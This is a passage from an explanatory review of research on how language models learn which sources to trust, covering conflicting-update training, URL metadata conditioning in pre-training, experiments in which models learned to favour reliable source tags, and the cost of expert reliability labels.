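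One remedy would be to reward the agent for choosing correctly between sources that conflict. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* suggests presenting the same question with a genuine update, with a plausible but false update, and with too little evidence to decide. The agent should change its answer only for the genuine update. Some genuine updates could come from obscure witnesses and some false ones from well-known institutions. Multiplying the credit for a citation by the publisher's rating would be the simplest remedy, but a worse one, because small and new publishers have no rating and agents would learn to favour famous institutions.

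The false updates are essential because reinforcement learning can also make a model more gullible. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that after such training, models from three families believed 74% to 100% of a selected set of false facts. Before this training, Qwen3-8B rejected such claims, including one that Harriet Tubman was born in Barnstable.

### Learning whom to trust during pre-training

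Developers can show a model where each training text came from by putting a label, such as its web address, in front of it during pre-training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) traces the idea to CTRL, a 2019 model whose users could steer its writing with such labels, and cites a later argument that the labels help a model recognise high-quality sources.

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained on documents labeled with their web addresses needed 60 billion tokens (words or parts of words) to perform as well as an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Labels that gave a document's topic or a score for its educational quality did not speed up training. The address may carry information that a single score loses.

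The labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found, in experiments with artificial languages, that models trained with labels were worse at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt, but did better when the prompt was long enough to show it. These results concern general performance, so they don't show whether labels help a model judge sources.

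*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested more directly whether a model learns more from a source that has proved reliable. Two random strings of characters, called tags, represented the sources. Each tag introduced definitions, such as that "xyz" stands for Cleopatra. The model also trained on questions and answers, such as that xyz was a queen. The definitions always agreed with these answers for one tag and never did for the other.

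The researchers then trained the model on new definitions from both tags, without any questions. Afterwards, it answered questions about a new name better if the reliable tag had introduced that name. The tags had no meaning of their own and nobody had graded either source for the model, so it must have learned the difference from each tag's track record.

The effect was small but grew with model size. Oddly, when asked directly whom a name stood for, the model did better on definitions marked with a new tag than on those marked with the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this, but the result reversed when they combined the two stages of training.

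The researchers also varied how reliable the tags were. When the good tag usually marked true definitions but sometimes marked false ones, the model absorbed those false definitions more than true definitions marked with the bad tag. A model can therefore give a source's reputation more weight than the truth of a particular statement, favouring an established institution when it is wrong and discounting a disreputable witness who is right. An assistant can correct for this if it retrieves other evidence when it answers and gives that evidence enough weight.

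### Grades from historians and analysts

None of these studies trained a model on reliability grades from historians or intelligence analysts, though others may have. Their training targets came from outlet ratings, search software, calculated probabilities, a model's own answers or checks on citations. The closest case is Aeneas, the system for Latin inscriptions, which learned from dates and places that historians had assigned. Those labels belong to external criticism and don't cover whether an inscription's author knew or told the truth.

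Cost is one likely reason, but it may be less of an obstacle than it looks. *TRACE* needed more than 140,000 labelled statements, far more than specialists could grade. But Schuster and colleagues changed a model's behaviour with 1,500 conflicts, and Huang, Liu and colleagues used 4,000 groups of problems. Specialists labelled about 2,500 items for Wilde and colleagues' *NewsBench*, so they could label enough examples to teach a model one narrow skill.

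Expert labels would be noisier than targets generated by a program. Developers could limit the noise by starting with questions experts usually agree on, such as dates and copying, and leaving overall grades for later.
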